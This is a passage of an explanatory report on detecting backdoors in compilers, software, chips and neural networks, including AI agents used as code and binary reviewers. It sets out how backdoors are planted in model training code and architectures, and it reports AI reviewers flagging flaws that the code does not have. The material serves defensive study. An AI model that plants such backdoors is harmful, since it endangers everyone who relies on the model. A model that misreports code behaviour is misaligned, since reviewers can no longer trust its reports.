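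The attack can fail as programmers rewrite the relevant source over the years, because the compiler must still recognize it. If the compiler ever fails to recognize its own source, the next version will not contain the malicious code. The XZ attacker didn't need such an elaborate method, because altering the release archive was enough to make the program differ from the source that people read.

### Checking a program against its source

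David A. Wheeler answered Thompson with a test called diverse double-compiling, which he published in 2005 and developed in a 2009 dissertation. It checks a suspect compiler using a second, independent one, which can be slow and old-fashioned as long as it can compile the suspect compiler's source.

| Step | If the suspect compiler is honest | If it contains Thompson's tricks |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the suspect's source with the second compiler | A compiler that behaves as the source prescribes, though its bytes differ from the suspect's | The same |
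| Compile the suspect's source again, using the compiler from the first step | An exact copy of the suspect | A clean compiler |
| Compare this result with the suspect, byte by byte | Identical | Different |

The second compilation is needed because two compilers rarely translate the same source into the same bytes. If the suspect compiler has no backdoor, it was built from the same source as the compiler from the first step, so the two should produce identical output when given identical input. Wheeler ran the test on four compilers, including the large and widely used GCC and a small one with a deliberate backdoor, which the test exposed.

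The test assumes that the second compiler doesn't contain the same malicious code. It may have faults or backdoors of its own, as long as they don't affect this compilation. The auditor also needs the exact source used to build the suspect compiler, a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, and a computer that runs the test correctly. A match proves that the compiler corresponds to its source, but someone still has to read that source.

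Reproducible builds apply a similar comparison to ordinary software. Developers remove differences between builds, such as dates and folder names, so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Several people can then build a program independently and compare results. If an intruder has tampered with one build server, its output won't match the others. The method works only if at least one builder is honest and someone makes the comparison. If all the builders use the same tampered compiler, they will all get the same tampered program, and comparing results won't reveal the tampering. The equivalent for a neural network would be to repeat its training and get the same weights, which is harder.

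Reproducible builds alone would not have exposed the XZ backdoor, because builders who started from Tan's release archive and followed the same packaging instructions could all have produced the same backdoored library. One of Tan's first patches, in November 2021, apparently fixed a reproducibility problem in XZ. The day before Freund's public announcement, after he had privately warned the distributions, Arch Linux switched to building the library from the public repository instead of the archive. Tan's altered script would have had no effect on such a build unless Tan had also put it in the repository, where people could have read it.

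## AI systems as reviewers of code and binaries

Commercial software and router firmware usually arrive as machine code without the source code. An auditor who suspects a backdoor therefore has to reverse-engineer the program, working out what it does from its machine instructions. This work is slow and specialized, but AI agents can now do some of it. An agent is a language model that can run other software and choose its next step from the results.

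Compiled code should be harder for an AI reviewer to inspect than source code but easier than a network's weights, which researchers have also had agents inspect. Compiling removes most names and rearranges the instructions for speed, but the result is still a series of steps that a patient reader can follow.

### Backdoors in compiled server software

*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of AI agents on BinaryAudit, a benchmark published by the software company Quesma. The researchers planted backdoors by hand in four open-source programs: the web server lighttpd, the SSH server Dropbear, the load balancer Sozu, and dnsmasq, which assigns addresses on local networks. In most tasks, an agent received only the compiled program and free reverse-engineering tools, including decompilers, which turn machine code back into rough C.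 It had to decide whether the program contained a backdoor and, if so, give the address of the function containing it. A correct "yes" earned no credit without the right address. A few tasks offered three programs and asked only which had backdoors. The researchers expected these tasks to be easier, but they weren't.

At launch in February 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 37%. In 28% of tests on clean programs, the models reported a backdoor or another problem that wasn't there. Grabowski and colleagues call the backdoors relatively obvious and think a skilled human could spot them fairly easily, but they give no human score.

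In one success, Claude Opus 4.5 took less than five minutes to find a backdoor in lighttpd that ran any command sent in an undocumented part of a web request. The model first searched the program and its 26 libraries for suspicious text and found nothing. It then listed the outside functions that each library used, and noticed that one library used a function for running commands. It traced the call, decompiled the function that made it, and checked that the server used that function. The function's name helped because it had survived in the binary and contained the words "debug header", whereas a careful attacker would have chosen a less revealing name.

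Claude Opus 4.6 missed a similar backdoor in dnsmasq, even though it found the right function and saw that the function ran a command. The model mistook the function for part of dnsmasq's legitimate script-running feature and never checked the source of the command, which was a message that any client could send.

Some of the false alarms described behavior that the code did not have. For example, Gemini 3 Pro reported that one server would run whatever text a user supplied for a certain numerical setting, but the source code reads that setting as a number and never runs it.

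Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* gives newer rankings of 26 models on 33 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 both score 49% at finding backdoors, and Gemini wrongly flags 17% of clean programs. GPT-5.2-Codex scores 46% with no false positives at its highest effort setting, but only 9% without that setting. Performance depends heavily on the program. Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gemini-3.1-pro-preview* page shows Gemini solving six dnsmasq backdoor tasks on every attempt, so most of its failures must be in the other programs.

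Gemini 3.1 Pro had no false positives, but it made only 99 attempts, three at each task, and only some were on clean programs. With so few attempts, its actual false positive rate could still be several percent. Grabowski and colleagues want a rate below 0.001% for practical use. To demonstrate that, a model would have to examine about 300,000 clean programs without a false positive. At a false positive rate of 17%, if one program in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about 0.3% of flags would be correct. However, the agent names a function, so an expert can check each flag fairly quickly.

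The rankings include no model newer than GPT-5.4, and current models would probably do better. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's own results on SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But SRE-Bench does not test backdoor detection, and the dnsmasq failure came after the reverse engineering had succeeded.

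### The record on accidental flaws

AI systems have found far more accidental flaws than planted backdoors. Techzine reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser after testing it with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had helped find in version 148.

Anthropic (2026) also runs its models over other organizations' open-source software and publishes the running totals. On November 2, 2026, they stood as follows.

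| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic sends the most serious findings for review first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed findings include duplicates and bugs that the maintainers will not fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reported findings to maintainers without having the firms review them first.

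An independent count by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is less flattering. It attributes 442 entries in the public CVE catalogue to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. It counts 217 fixes, but includes only those marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck also followed 34 reports to curl, a widely used data transfer tool. The maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities, and had not yet judged nine. A rejected report can still describe an ordinary bug, and curl is only one project. Still, the maintainers confirmed 24% of the 25 reports they judged, far below 94%. The gap suggests that a maintainer and a security firm can mean quite different things by a real vulnerability.

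Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, ran a system called NOVA on 3,915 open-source projects and counted 14,090 vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026). Only 8% were of the kinds that fuzzers usually find. Many of the rest were authorization flaws, a type that the Chromium OS reviewers mostly missed. But NOVA confirmed its own findings, and Unit 42 has not named any of the affected projects, so outsiders cannot check the count.

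Maintainers' complaints are indirect evidence that AI systems' findings have improved. The curl project stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 because so many AI-generated ones were worthless. By the summer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, maintainers were struggling with too many genuine findings instead. Messages to the OpenSSL team's security inbox had increased from about nine a month to about 70.

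### Does this success carry over to backdoors?

An AI system that is good at finding accidental bugs is probably also good at finding backdoors disguised as bugs. If someone deliberately leaves out a length check, a system that is good at spotting missing length checks can find the flaw without knowing that it was deliberate. Better bug-finding therefore makes it harder to hide a deniable backdoor in source code.

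The evidence is much weaker for other backdoors. The counts above are not detection rates, because nobody knows how many flaws the models missed. A system could succeed at finding accidental flaws, reporting thousands of real vulnerabilities in a collection of programs, and still miss the only backdoor.

Accidental flaws and backdoors also have to be confirmed differently. Roughly seven in ten of the CVE entries on Anthropic's dashboard concern errors in handling memory, which an agent can often confirm by writing an input that makes the program crash or misbehave. A backdoor works as its author intended, so running it proves only that the function exists. Someone still has to decide whether the function belongs there, and Opus 4.6 failed at that step on dnsmasq. Claude models have also found accidental flaws in dnsmasq, including a memory error that Anthropic lists as high severity. Models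 can therefore find accidental flaws in a program and misjudge a backdoor in the same program, though the comparison is loose because the models may have differed and the BinaryAudit agents had no source code.

Attackers can use the same models. Grabowski and colleagues expect attackers to revise their malicious code until publicly available models fail to detect it, and suggest that defenders will need private models.

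### Comparing a program's behaviour before and after a change

An auditor who has an earlier version of a program can take the easier approach of looking for what the new version does that the old one didn't. Kokkonis and colleagues built LILY, a tool that does this by running both versions. LILY uses no language model. Like the researchers' earlier tool, it fuzzes a program and monitors the program's requests to the operating system. Project maintainers can run it on each commit or on a whole release.

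LILY fuzzes the new version for ten minutes, starting from inputs that it saved while testing earlier versions. For each input, it records the types of request the program makes, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm only if the new version makes a combination of requests that it makes on none of the saved inputs and that the old version doesn't make on the same input. This avoids alarms for ordinary new features, which tend to show up on the saved inputs too, and for oddities that the program has always had.

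The researchers tested LILY on 13 programs with backdoors, three from real attacks and ten they made themselves. They repeated each test 20 times because fuzzing is partly random.

| | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that caught the backdoor | 90% | 83% |
| Runs that flagged a clean version | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| The same, if LILY flagged everything new | 10% | 58% |
| The same, if LILY flagged everything unusual | 14% | 20% |

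LILY caught every backdoor in at least one run, but it caught backdoors in releases of the image library libpng in only 31 of 80 runs. Two releases of one sound library accounted for 40 of its 43 false alarms on releases. If one in 1,000 commits and one in 1,000 releases contained a backdoor, about 31% of LILY's alarms on commits would be correct, compared with about 2% of its alarms on releases.

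LILY also shows a reviewer which changed lines ran on the suspicious input and led to the unusual requests. In the backdoored release of vsFTPd, where typing ":)" in the username gave an attacker full control of the machine, LILY narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven. The average changes between releases of the 13 programs total 6,026,130 lines, while LILY's reports on them total 69. Every report included code that revealed the backdoor.

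These results don't prove that LILY detects backdoors better than the agents in BinaryAudit, because LILY had the source code and an earlier version of each program, and the agents had neither. LILY treats the earlier version as clean, so it can't find a backdoor that was already there. It also depends on the fuzzer reaching the trigger. In a sample of 337 commits, the fuzzer covered only about 32% of the relevant lines on average. The fuzzer would be unlikely to trigger a backdoor that responds only to a secret cryptographic key, as the one in XZ did.

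Attackers could also try to corrupt the saved inputs. They might first add only the trigger's condition, with no payload, so that LILY saves inputs that match it and later treats them as normal. When Kokkonis and colleagues simulated this with 100 such inputs, the detection rate fell to 54% for commits and 46% for releases. A stricter mode restored the detection rates but raised false alarms to about 3% for commits and 18% for releases.

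### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Many companies now use AI to review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Researchers often score these reviewers by whether they block harmful requests. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, point out that a reviewer can block a harmful request for a reason unrelated to the harm. In one of their cases, a change let users open other people's projects because the program never checked who owned the project. The AI reviewer blocked the change but complained about how it displayed secret information, so a developer who fixed only that problem would still have let users open other people's projects.

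Chen and colleagues assembled 89 harmful pull requests and 50 harmless ones, and specified in advance which flaw the reviewer had to name in each harmful request. The harmful requests come from real flaws and security fixes rather than from known sabotage, although the paper labels them "malicious". The researchers also built a reviewer, PRGuard, which first describes what the change does and gathers related code from the rest of the project. It then proposes a specific flaw, checks in a separate step whether the code supports the proposal, and blocks the request only if it does.

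In a comparison on 31 harmful requests, CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, blocked 24 but named the real flaw in only 16. PRGuard, running on a DeepSeek model, blocked 22 and named the flaw in 22. In 14 of the requests, the flaw was a missing check. Each system blocked nine of these, but CodeRabbit named the missing check in three and PRGuard in nine.

Twelve of the 31 cases were flaws that PRGuard itself had discovered while running on a different model, and separating them changes the picture.

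| | 19 cases from project histories | 12 cases that PRGuard had discovered |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | 14 blocked, 12 named | 10 blocked, 4 named |
| PRGuard with DeepSeek | 12 blocked, 12 named | 10 blocked, 10 named |

PRGuard's advantage in naming flaws comes entirely from the cases it had discovered. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the selection favours PRGuard's original version, and it may well favour the DeepSeek version too. Their point about scoring holds whichever system is better, because CodeRabbit blocked requests for the wrong reason in both groups.

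CodeRabbit did worst when the evidence was outside the changed files. It named the flaw in none of those seven cases, compared with 16 of the other 24. The human reviewers of Chromium OS had similar trouble with flaws they could recognize only by following code across files.

### The dispute over replacing human reviewers

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that AI agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary. In his view, they can serve every purpose of review, including finding defects and explaining changes to colleagues, more cheaply than people can. He also thinks that having people review AI-written code is a dead end, because the code looks plausible and arrives faster than anyone can read it, so reviewers end up approving it without real scrutiny.

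The experiments on human reviewers support part of this, since people do miss many flaws. Monperrus's evidence that agents do better is weaker. He presents no new experiment and relies heavily on SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair problems that users have reported. Those agents know that something is wrong, whereas a reviewer has to find that out, and human reviewers did far better when told to look for a vulnerability. None of the studies described here tested human reviewers and AI agents on the same planted backdoors.

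Monperrus himself answers several objections, including that an agent may silently approve a change where an unsure human would speak up. In the dnsmasq case, for example, a maintainer who saw only the final answer would not learn that the model had found the right function and dismissed it. Monperrus proposes training agents to express uncertainty and requiring several of them to agree before a change goes in. Requiring agreement would also block more harmless changes. PRGuard with DeepSeek blocked four of the 50 harmless requests, or 8%. If three reviewers with that rate made their mistakes independently, requiring all three to agree would block 22% of harmless changes.

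AI reviewers may share blind spots, though, as human colleagues do. A model that tends to introduce a certain flaw may also tend to overlook it. Monperrus suggests using models that specialize in security, but different users of AI tools already seem to find many of the same flaws, so they probably miss many of the same ones too. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May 2026 that the kernel's security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because researchers with the same tools kept reporting the same vulnerabilities.

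Text that the contributor puts in the change can also sway an agent's judgement, and Monperrus concedes that nobody has a complete defence against this.

Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes and let agents approve routine ones. That may be sensible when contributors are honest, but a saboteur will try to make a harmful change look routine, as the XZ attacker did with the test files. Under this proposal, the agent would usually have to recognize a change as high-risk before a human saw it.

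The largest published effort to use AI to find flaws still depends on people. Anthropic pays six outside firms to check its models' findings and calls human review the limiting step. Monperrus could cite this as proof that human review doesn't scale. His critics could reply that the curl maintainers rejected most of the reports they had judged.

Some professional auditors use agents to build tools for their own reviews. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, describes how the security firm Trail of Bits prepared to audit Miden VM, a system for producing cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. The system had its own programming language and almost no analysis tools. Over six months, the firm's agents built a decompiler, a static analysis tool and a mathematical model of how the system runs programs. The tools exposed an unchecked input that would have let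 an attacker forge signatures and steal users' money. Work on the model also produced 95 proofs that parts of the system's core library are correct. A computer can check each step of these proofs, so the auditors don't have to trust the agents' reasoning.

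## Hardware: comparing chips with their designs

As with programs, the form of a chip that people can read is different from the form that runs. Engineers write a chip's design in a hardware description language such as Verilog, which looks like a programming language. Software turns this code into a netlist, which lists the chip's logic gates and the connections between them, and then into a layout, which fixes the shape and position of every part. A factory makes the chip from the layout. Factories for the most advanced chips cost billions of dollars, so most design companies have to use someone else's, as Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) explain in *T-TER*.

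Someone at the factory, or anyone who intercepts the layout on its way there, could therefore change the chip without changing the code the engineers reviewed. Researchers call a malicious change to a chip a hardware Trojan. It may add a backdoor or simply disable the chip. Confirmed examples are scarce, so researchers test their detection methods on Trojans they have made themselves.

### A red team and a blue team

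In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether an auditor can find such changes by comparing a chip with its layout file. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, which the industry labels 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). A smaller number means smaller, more tightly packed parts.

A layout consists largely of standard cells, ready-made blocks from a library that each do one small logical job. A NAND cell, for example, outputs 0 only if both of its inputs are 1. Filler cells do nothing and occupy the gaps. For each chip, the red team made ten changes at random positions. Four replaced filler with a logic cell, and six replaced one logic cell with another. The 40 changes affected about one cell in 85,000.

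The red team could not alter finished chips. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips, changed the layout files instead. If a chip really had a NOR cell in some position, he could make the file show a NAND cell there, as if a saboteur had swapped the two during manufacturing. The blue team didn't know what he had changed or where, and worked through these steps:

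1. Mill and etch away the silicon from the back of the chip to expose the lowest layer, which holds the cells.
2. Photograph this layer piece by piece with a scanning electron microscope and stitch the images together.
3. Align the stitched picture with the layout file. The view from the back is a mirror image, and stitching distorts it slightly, so software has to flip and stretch it.
4. Cut out the image of each cell and label it with the type that the file gives for that position.
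5. Look for added cells. Logic cells contain vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots, so dots in a filler position are suspicious.
6. Look for replaced cells by comparing each logic cell with a reference image of its type. Where two types look alike, compare the pattern of vias as well.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
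| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Missed changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of computing | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and wrongly flagged 517 cells, about 0.015% of the clean ones. Because the changes were so rare, only 7% of all flags were correct, and only 2% of those on the 28 nm chip. Still, an analyst would only have to check 554 cells instead of 3.4 million. The software can't confirm by itself that a chip is unmodified, because dust and poor images would produce flags on an unmodified chip too. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms, and on the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair could hide a whole row of cells. The researchers expect a clean room and a better microscope to help.

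The inspection also destroys the chip, so a buyer can check only a sample. If the factory has altered every chip, checking one is enough. If it has altered one chip in a hundred, a buyer who takes apart ten at random has about a 10% chance of picking an altered one.

### Which of the two is wrong?

The comparison can show that a chip and a file differ, but not which of them somebody tampered with. In this experiment the chips were the unaltered originals and the files were the altered copies, but the software would have worked equally well if the chips had been altered instead. An auditor can blame the chip only if she already trusts the file. Puschner and colleagues assume that she can trust it, because in their threat model the saboteur acts only during manufacturing or transport.

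If someone hid a backdoor in the hardware description code, the factory would build it into the chip, and comparing the chip with its design would find nothing. The backdoor could also come from a supplier, since chip designers often buy whole blocks of circuitry, or from the design software. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) points out that a few extra lines could go unnoticed in a design tool with millions of lines of code. Such a tool could insert a Trojan while translating a clean design, much as Thompson's compiler did with a clean login program.

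### Checking a design without a reference

Engineers can review hardware description code as they review other source code. They probably miss a good share of the flaws in it too, although none of the experiments on human reviewers described earlier used hardware code. A netlist is much harder to read because it records individual gates and wires, so a reviewer has to work out what a group of gates is for, as with machine code.

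Engineers also simulate a design before manufacture, feeding inputs to a software model of the chip and recording what each signal does. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, note that testing works better at this stage than on a finished chip. Test-generation software tries to exercise all the gates in the netlist, including a Trojan's gates if they are there. It doesn't target gates that a factory adds later, because they aren't in the netlist.

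Formal verification proves mathematically that a design has a stated property for every possible input. It can prove that a netlist does the same thing as the code it came from, with that code again serving as the trusted reference. Without a reference, the auditor has to choose which properties to prove. She might prove that an ordinary program can never give itself administrator privileges, but the chip could still leak encryption keys.

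A company that buys a finished processor may have neither the design nor a trustworthy specimen. For this situation, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *COVERT*, borrow knowledge from a different processor that follows the same or a similar set of instructions and has a public design. They simulate the public design running ordinary programs and measure how often each signal is 1 and how often it is 0:

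```
rarity = min(share of time at 0, share of time at 1)
```

A signal that has the value 1 during three of 10,000 clock cycles scores 0.0003. An attacker can hide a trigger well in low-scoring signals, because normal use seldom activates them. COVERT traces each of these signals back through the design to the instructions that influence it. A language model then writes a short program intended to cause the rare event. If the program fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again.

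Hasan and colleagues developed the test programs on one open-source processor and ran them on two others, which they treated as black boxes. The programs triggered more than 80% of the rarest 5% of events. A tester would still have to notice when a triggered event made the chip do something wrong.

### Why rare triggers escape testing

In *ATTRITION*, Gohil, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied Trojans that activate only when four rare signals occur at the same moment. In one of their processors, a signal counted as rare if it took its unusual value less than once in 10,000 cycles. If four such signals were independent, they would coincide less than once in 10^16 cycles. A chip running at a billion cycles a second would take about four months to run that many. Testing every combination isn't practical either, because 1,000 rare signals can form about 41 billion groups of four.

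Trojan detectors therefore choose inputs that make rare signals more likely. Some then check the chip's outputs, and others look for unusual physical effects, such as extra power consumption. Gohil and colleagues examined eight published detectors, four of each kind. Their developers had all evaluated them on Trojans with randomly chosen triggers, whereas a real saboteur would choose a trigger that tests are unlikely to reach.

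ATTRITION is a program that imitates such a saboteur. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to find rare signals that can occur together but seldom do. It doesn't need to see the tests in advance. TARMAC, the best output-checking detector, activated 85% of the random Trojans but only 24% of ATTRITION's. Even when Gohil and colleagues combined the tests from all four such detectors, 64% of ATTRITION's Trojans escaped.

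ATTRITION's Trojans evaded detection much more often than random ones on average, but the paper's headline figures exaggerate the difference. It reports that they evaded TARMAC 47 times as successfully, which is an average of the ratios for eight designs. In several designs almost no random Trojans escaped, which makes the ratio huge. The average share that escaped rose from 14% for random Trojans to 75% for ATTRITION's, or about fivefold. The paper's figure of 211 times for the best power-based detector depends almost entirely on one encryption circuit. Across all eight designs, the share that escaped this detector rose from 45% to 83%, and on two processors ATTRITION's Trojans were no harder to detect than random ones.

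These detectors are for Trojans added at the factory, so the results don't measure how well engineers would find a backdoor by reading a design. But the results are a reason to be cautious about the blue team's detection rate, because Puschner's red team also made its changes at random.

### Changes below the level of the wiring

Some changes to a chip are almost invisible under a microscope. Manufacturers add small amounts of impurities, called dopants, to silicon to control how each transistor conducts electricity. Becker and colleagues showed that a factory could swap the type of dopant in a few transistors so that certain gates always gave the same output, without changing any wires or the outlines of the transistors.

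They applied this to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which programs can use to make encryption keys. An attacker should have to search 2^128 possibilities to guess one of its numbers, but the altered version let an attacker reduce this to 2^32, or about four billion, which a computer can search easily. The numbers still passed standard tests of randomness, because they looked random to anyone who didn't know about the change.

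The generator also passed its built-in self-test. As Dubrova and colleagues explain, the self-test feeds the circuit a fixed series of inputs and condenses the results into a 32-bit code. Many faulty circuits produce the correct code by chance, and an attacker who knows the inputs can look for one in advance. Dubrova and colleagues propose making the inputs depend on a key that the owner programs into the chip after manufacture, so the factory can't prepare for them.

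Becker and colleagues assumed that optical inspection would miss the dopants. A year after they first presented the attack, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, used an electron microscope to distinguish all the relevant dopant combinations on a chip that worked on the same principle. Their method requires an auditor to photograph an additional layer, which can take up to 16 times as many images as a layer of metal wiring. Dopant changes are therefore detectable, but few buyers would accept the cost of checking a large chip for them.

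### A Trojan made of two cells

Saboteurs can usually hide a hardware Trojan from tests or from microscopes, but not both. Yang, Hicks and colleagues explain in their slides on A2, a processor Trojan, that a trigger that hides a Trojan from tests normally needs extra circuitry, which inspectors can see. A Trojan without a trigger can be tiny, but tests can catch it because it is always active.

Yang and colleagues (2016) designed the A2 Trojan to avoid both problems. It adds only two cells to the chip, a logic gate and a capacitor, which stores electric charge. The capacitor makes the Trojan analogue, meaning that it doesn't work purely with zeros and ones. An attacker can then use an ordinary program to gain an administrator's control of the processor.

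In 2019, Trippel and colleagues considered every existing defence ineffective against A2. Later results from Puschner and colleagues are more encouraging, since the blue team found all 16 added cells. An auditor who photographed a chip containing A2 might well notice its two added cells. However, the red team did not include an A2 Trojan, and the capacitor in A2 may look different from a standard cell.

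Trippel and colleagues prefer to prevent the attack. A Trojan like A2 must connect to a wire that matters for security, or at least run a wire right next to it. Their countermeasure surrounds such wires with guard wires, with an overhead of about 1%. If someone cuts or moves a guard wire, an electrical pulse sent along it reflects differently. The designers have to decide beforehand which wires need guarding, and an attacker may find one they overlooked.

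### Cells that look the same

Puschner and colleagues could not tell why their method missed three replacements on the 28 nm chip. The images were poorer than those of the other chips, but the cells might also have been more alike. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images to distinguish between the two explanations.

The researchers combined up to 50 examples of each type of cell into one map of its vias to reduce the effect of poor images. They then compared the maps of all cells with the same width but different functions. The similarity score is the number of matching vias divided by the total, counting each matched pair once. If 12 of 16 vias match, the score is 0.75, and a score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

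The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older chips and 0.5 for the 28 nm chip. Five pairs in the 28 nm library scored 1, as did one pair each in the 90 and 40 nm libraries. The closest pair in the 65 nm library scored 0.97. Better images would reduce noise but would not make identical via patterns distinguishable.

Most of the closest pairs were logical opposites, which Dorschel and colleagues call invisible inversions. A buffer passes a signal on unchanged, while an inverter turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Replacing one with the other can reverse a decision without changing the wiring. In a design for a small processor, two such swaps at 28 nm or three at 65 nm were enough to make its privilege check always pass.

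Dorschel and colleagues inferred from existing images of the same cells that the swaps would be invisible, but they did not manufacture these processors. The claim is weaker for the 65 nm version, because their method detected roughly half or more of the swaps between the most similar cells in that library. The Trojan also has no trigger, so any program that tried a forbidden operation would reveal it.

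With the same via maps, Dorschel and colleagues found all 24 of the original replacements, including the three the blue team had missed, though they had the earlier results to work from. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where bright specks in the images looked like vias. The paper claims fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but its table shows a reduction on only two.

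The three missed cells were therefore not perfect lookalikes. The red team happened to choose swaps that were easier to detect than those an informed saboteur would choose, so the detection rate of 37 out of 40 doesn't apply to a saboteur who picks from the identical pairs.

Designers can remove this opportunity by avoiding cells that look alike. When Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use any of the nine types of cell in the five identical pairs, the 28 nm processor's area, timing and power consumption each got worse by less than 0.05%. A saboteur could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would now look different from the cell it replaced. The team also wants manufacturers to give every type of cell its own via pattern, and recommends protecting layout files against changes on the way to the factory. None of these measures stops a factory from altering dopants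 or redesigning the cells themselves.

### Differences without explanations

The blue team could find a swapped cell without knowing what the chip was for. A factory is supposed to add nothing to a design, so any real difference between the chip and its layout is suspicious, and the auditor can work out what it does later. An engineer who has only an unfamiliar design must first work out what its parts do, because any rarely active signal might belong to a trigger or to a legitimate error handler. The AI agents that searched compiled programs for backdoors faced the same problem.

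Comparing a copy with a reference is less decisive when the two are supposed to differ, as with a new release of a program or a language model fine-tuned from a known checkpoint.

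## Backdoors in the code that trains, defines and runs a model

Code review is most likely to find a backdoor in the software that trains, defines, converts and loads a network, because that software is mostly readable.

### A second task in the training code

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones, so an attacker who controls how the loss is calculated can control what the network learns. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov changed only this calculation. They call their attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the running code or the finished model.

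The tampered code makes copies of the training examples, adds the trigger to them, and pairs them with the answers that the attacker wants. It then computes a loss for these copies as well and returns a weighted sum:

```
loss = a · (loss on the real task) + b · (loss on the hidden task)
```

Training reduces the sum, so the network learns both tasks. The code computes a and b during training because the attacker never sees the model and can't know in advance which balance will suit it. He can also add a third term that penalizes the network for being detectable by known checks, much as Khilar did.

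| Real task | Hidden task | Real-task accuracy, clean and backdoored | Hidden-task accuracy, clean and backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize objects in photos | Answer "hen" when a small pattern of pixels appears | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
| Count the faces in a photo | Identify four particular people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
| Judge whether a film review is positive | Call any review that mentions Ed Wood positive | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

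A buyer who measured only accuracy on the real task would not notice the backdoor. In the film example, the attacker doesn't have to supply the trigger, because other people will write reviews that mention the director.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov believe that code inspection can discover such changes, which seems right in principle. Legitimate code for calculating the loss rarely needs to alter the training examples or run the network extra times, so a reviewer can look for those operations. But they did not test any reviewers, so they have no detection rate to report.

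Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reported in 2020 that the three most popular repositories built on PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for neural networks, tested only whether the loss had the right dimensions. A tampered loss has the same dimensions, so this test would not catch it. Checking the loss values is harder because results on graphics processors vary with the hardware and some randomness. The projects may test more thoroughly now.

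The attack also slows training and uses more memory, which could reveal it, as slow logins revealed the XZ backdoor. But Freund could compare the slow logins with normal ones, while someone training a new model on her own hardware often doesn't know how long training should take.

An attacker can also hide such a change outside the loss. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier attacks that use the order in which training examples arrive or the routines that vary those examples. An attack by Goldwasser and colleagues tampers only with the random numbers that training uses.

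### A trigger detector in the network's structure

Retraining a network from scratch with clean code and data removes any backdoor in its weights, because it discards the old weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues put a backdoor in the architecture definition instead.

The trigger was a tiny black-and-white checkerboard in the corner of an image. A detector built into the network reads the original image, applies fixed arithmetic to it, and feeds the result into a layer near the end. On ordinary images the detector adds almost nothing. When the checkerboard is present, it adds numbers large enough to overwhelm the network's own calculation, making the answer useless.

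The detector needs its own connection to the original image because the attacker doesn't know what weights the user's training will produce, so he can't predict what the checkerboard will look like after the image has passed through several layers. A reviewer could notice this extra connection in the model's definition.

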